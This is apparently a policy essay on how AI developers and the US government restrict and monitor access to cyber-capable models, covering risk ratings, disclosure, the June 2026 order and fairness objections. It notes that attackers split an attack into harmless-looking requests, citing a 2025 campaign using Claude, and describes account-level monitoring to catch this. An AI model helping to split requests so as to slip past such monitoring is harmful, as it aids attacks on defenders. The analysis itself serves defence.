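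The ratings can also separate requests that look alike. For example, a user might ask how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer or on a particular brand of network equipment. Standard lists of hacking techniques put both in the same category. But office administrators often do this on Windows, where it takes little skill and antivirus software would probably notice an attacker doing it. Doing it on the network equipment is rarer, needs an expert and is harder to detect, so the team rated that request as riskier.

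Linder and colleagues estimate harm one response at a time, because a few skilled attackers cause most of the damage. They add up benefits across all users, because defenders gain a little from each of many answers. A routine question can therefore be worth answering even if the answer would slightly help a criminal.

The biggest weakness is that an attacker can divide an attack into requests that each look harmless. A Chinese state-sponsored group did this with Claude in 2025, in a campaign against about thirty targets. Experts also disagree about some ratings, and tend to judge how common a request is by where they have worked. A developer would need software to assign the ratings automatically, which the team has not built.

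The framework also takes little account of whether people can get the same answer elsewhere. The complexity rating helps identify answers that anyone could find with a search engine, but an expert-level answer may be just as easy to get from an open-weight model. Refusing it would then mostly affect defenders whose employers forbid them to use such models. A developer could correct for this by testing the same request on the best open-weight model before setting a rule.

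### Monitoring and conditions for change

To catch attackers who split up their requests, a developer has to look at everything an account does over days or weeks. This is much easier when the user has stated a specific defensive task. If a supplier of pump software said it would scan its own code and then starts scanning a bank's website, the developer has an obvious reason to ask why. If the supplier had said only that it worked in cybersecurity, the same activity might look normal.

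Monitoring also creates a risk for defenders, because the records may contain unrepaired flaws in their systems that anyone who steals the records could exploit. Some defenders will not accept that risk, so a developer that insists on keeping everything may lose the users it most wanted. The developer could keep detailed records for a short time and only summaries after that, but an attack that unfolded over several months would then be harder to spot.

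Before giving anyone access, the developer should decide what would lead it to widen or suspend that access. In the water example, it might open the service to everyone once an open-weight model can find 90% of the same flaws, or once most utilities have installed the repairs. It might suspend a single user if their password is stolen, but suspend the whole service only if someone has used it for an attack that would not have been possible with other tools.

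Recent withdrawals show why such conditions should be specific. The US order of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals and had to cut off everybody. A developer that can switch off one user, one country or one function has less reason to cut off everyone. Planet's hold on satellite images had no end date. A restriction is less likely to outlast its purpose if it expires unless someone renews it and gives a reason.

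An open-weight release cannot be withdrawn, so a developer has to answer the seventh question before publishing. It should want stronger evidence of safety than it would for a service it can switch off. That evidence can include which other models are available, since publishing a model changes much less if an equally capable open model already exists.

### Staff, money and distribution

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that defenders will waste a head start unless someone helps them use it. It compares this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many vulnerable old people did not take them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

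Someone has to decide whom to help first. One option is to start with companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for their customers. Another is to start with sectors where an attack would do the most harm, such as power and water. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long repairs take. An electricity grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, but a damaged water plant could be out of service for days.

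Most of these organisations need a finished tool rather than a model. A hospital cannot let an AI agent change a network that patients depend on, and even an ordinary update can do damage if nobody has tested it properly. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulated hospitals where engineers can test the tools safely.

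Hospitals and utilities also need people who can install and supervise the tools. Banks compete for the same specialists and pay more, and training new ones takes years. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to promise to buy tools that work and to pay for engineers to spend time inside these organisations. IAPS also proposes grants, training and services in which the government does the security work itself. These services would suit the smallest organisations best, because a utility with no security staff can use them immediately.

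A government can easily spend money on finding flaws when repairing them needs more help. The American executive order of June 2026 told officials to look for grants that could support people developing AI to find flaws, but Glasswing has already found far more than volunteers can repair. The order also set up the clearinghouse that coordinates repairs and expanded a government hiring scheme for security specialists. Both should be more useful than the grants.

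### Warning the government before release

A head start can also be used to tell defenders what is coming. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a system modelled on how researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as a company's own testers or an outside researcher, would report it privately to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies that could prepare a defence.

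In one hypothetical case, a company discovers before release that its model is good at a certain kind of cyberattack, and works with the government to use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it helps to design pathogens. The government cannot fix this problem the way it can fix software, but it can follow the technology's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

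A warning is easier to share than a capability, because an agency can start preparing without having the model. But sharing warnings still carries risk, since the coordinator would gradually collect a list of the most dangerous things AI can do, which is the kind of information Bostrom thought could direct attackers' attention.

The system also needs a clear definition of what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies that fear penalties might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might report nothing because they are unsure whether the law protects them.

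The proposal built on an order by President Biden that required some developers to report to the government. President Trump later repealed that order. The proposal would still be useful without it, but would depend more on companies volunteering bad news about their own products.

### The US framework of June 2026

President Trump's own approach gives the government access to the model as well as the warning. On 2 June 2026 he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order under which a developer can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking skill. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is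 voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

The 30 days seem to have been a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Whether 30 days is a good length depends partly on how attackers catch up. If a rival will have an equal model five months after the first one is ready, a month of government review takes away a fifth of other defenders' head start. If rivals mostly catch up by copying the model's answers, they cannot begin until it is available, so the review shortens that head start much less.

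Officials finished a more detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework limits which staff can use a model during the 30 days, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed records of access. Those are sensible precautions against leaks. But Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, so a developer might not know whether its model was covered.

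The framework leaves out open models. This is a large gap, because the weeks before release are the only time anyone can stop an open model from spreading. But including them might not have achieved much. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about.

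American companies do care, and some critics doubt that they have a real choice. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner notes that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic only ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model openly. The government approved a broad launch on about 8 July. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it had just seen the government impose export controls on a company that had not.

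Others think the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers it a useful basis for regulation but faults the president for not making it compulsory. According to another essay in Just Security, he could not lawfully have done so without a statute. These criticisms are compatible, since a law could require every developer to cooperate and also limit what officials may demand. Informal pressure does neither reliably.

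### Objections about power and fairness

Restricting access to a model gives a lot of power to whoever decides who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the best model may find flaws that its competitors cannot, and the developer can sell a product it considers too dangerous for the general public. The developer may therefore have a commercial reason to prefer large customers, even when a smaller organisation would do more good with the model.

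Letting a government choose who gets access does not solve the problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that by September 2026 companies were eager to become trusted partners but confused about how the programme worked. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that keeping the rules secret favours big companies, which have read them. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

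As long as a capability is too dangerous for everyone to have, someone must choose who gets it, so the best response is to make that choice easier to challenge. The developer or government can publish its criteria, give rejected applicants a reason and let someone independent hear appeals. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would help attackers very little. The case for keeping the government's test questions secret is stronger, because publishing them could reveal which weaknesses worry it most and let developers train their models to pass.

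The US government has resisted even limited openness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement two months earlier. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

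*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that countries without access will turn to open-weight models, often Chinese ones, or try to build their own. Singapore's national programme already uses Alibaba's Qwen. If this continues, American developers will be able to monitor less of the world's AI use and American defenders will have less influence over it. The trend began before the restrictions of 2026, since Latin America's Latam-GPT was announced in February, two months before Mythos Preview. But countries that could lose access to a model overnight have good reason to develop or adopt an alternative.

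Poorer countries still gain something when a restricted model improves software that everyone uses. Someone in Lagos who updates Firefox gets the same repairs as someone in London. These repairs don't help a health ministry whose records system came from a small local company. Developers could reach more of these systems by giving national cyber emergency teams access to the model, since those teams help organisations in their own country. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies, but many of the countries with the fewest defenders are not American allies.

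Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say. If only chosen partners can use a model, a company can exaggerate the model's abilities to impress investors, or its safety to satisfy regulators, and few people can dispute the claims. Developers can reduce the problem by giving independent evaluators separate access and by publishing results that others can check, as Anthropic did with its ledger of software flaws. But evaluators do not always get the access they need. Hurel notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to let the EU's AI Office test their models because the office also regulates them.

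Governments may themselves misuse the capabilities they receive. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holds up a model made by a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out. Misuse can also occur without corruption. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer exploiting a flaw to reporting it. The June order allows conditions on how officials use a model, but it does not require them to report the flaws they find with it.

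Governments should not be shut out, because they run many of the systems that need protection and know things about attackers that companies do not. Hurel would apply ordinary security rules to them. Officials should get only the access they need for a stated purpose, for a fixed time, and developers should be able to revoke it. She also wants developers to agree on common terms, because a company negotiating alone would struggle to refuse a government that is also its customer. The EU offers a partial example, since its AI Office has a published legal basis for demanding access to models.

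Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, as long as the government discloses the restriction, the company can challenge it in court and Congress can overturn it. With these safeguards, officials could still have acted quickly against Fable 5 in June, but they would have had to explain themselves while the order was still in force.
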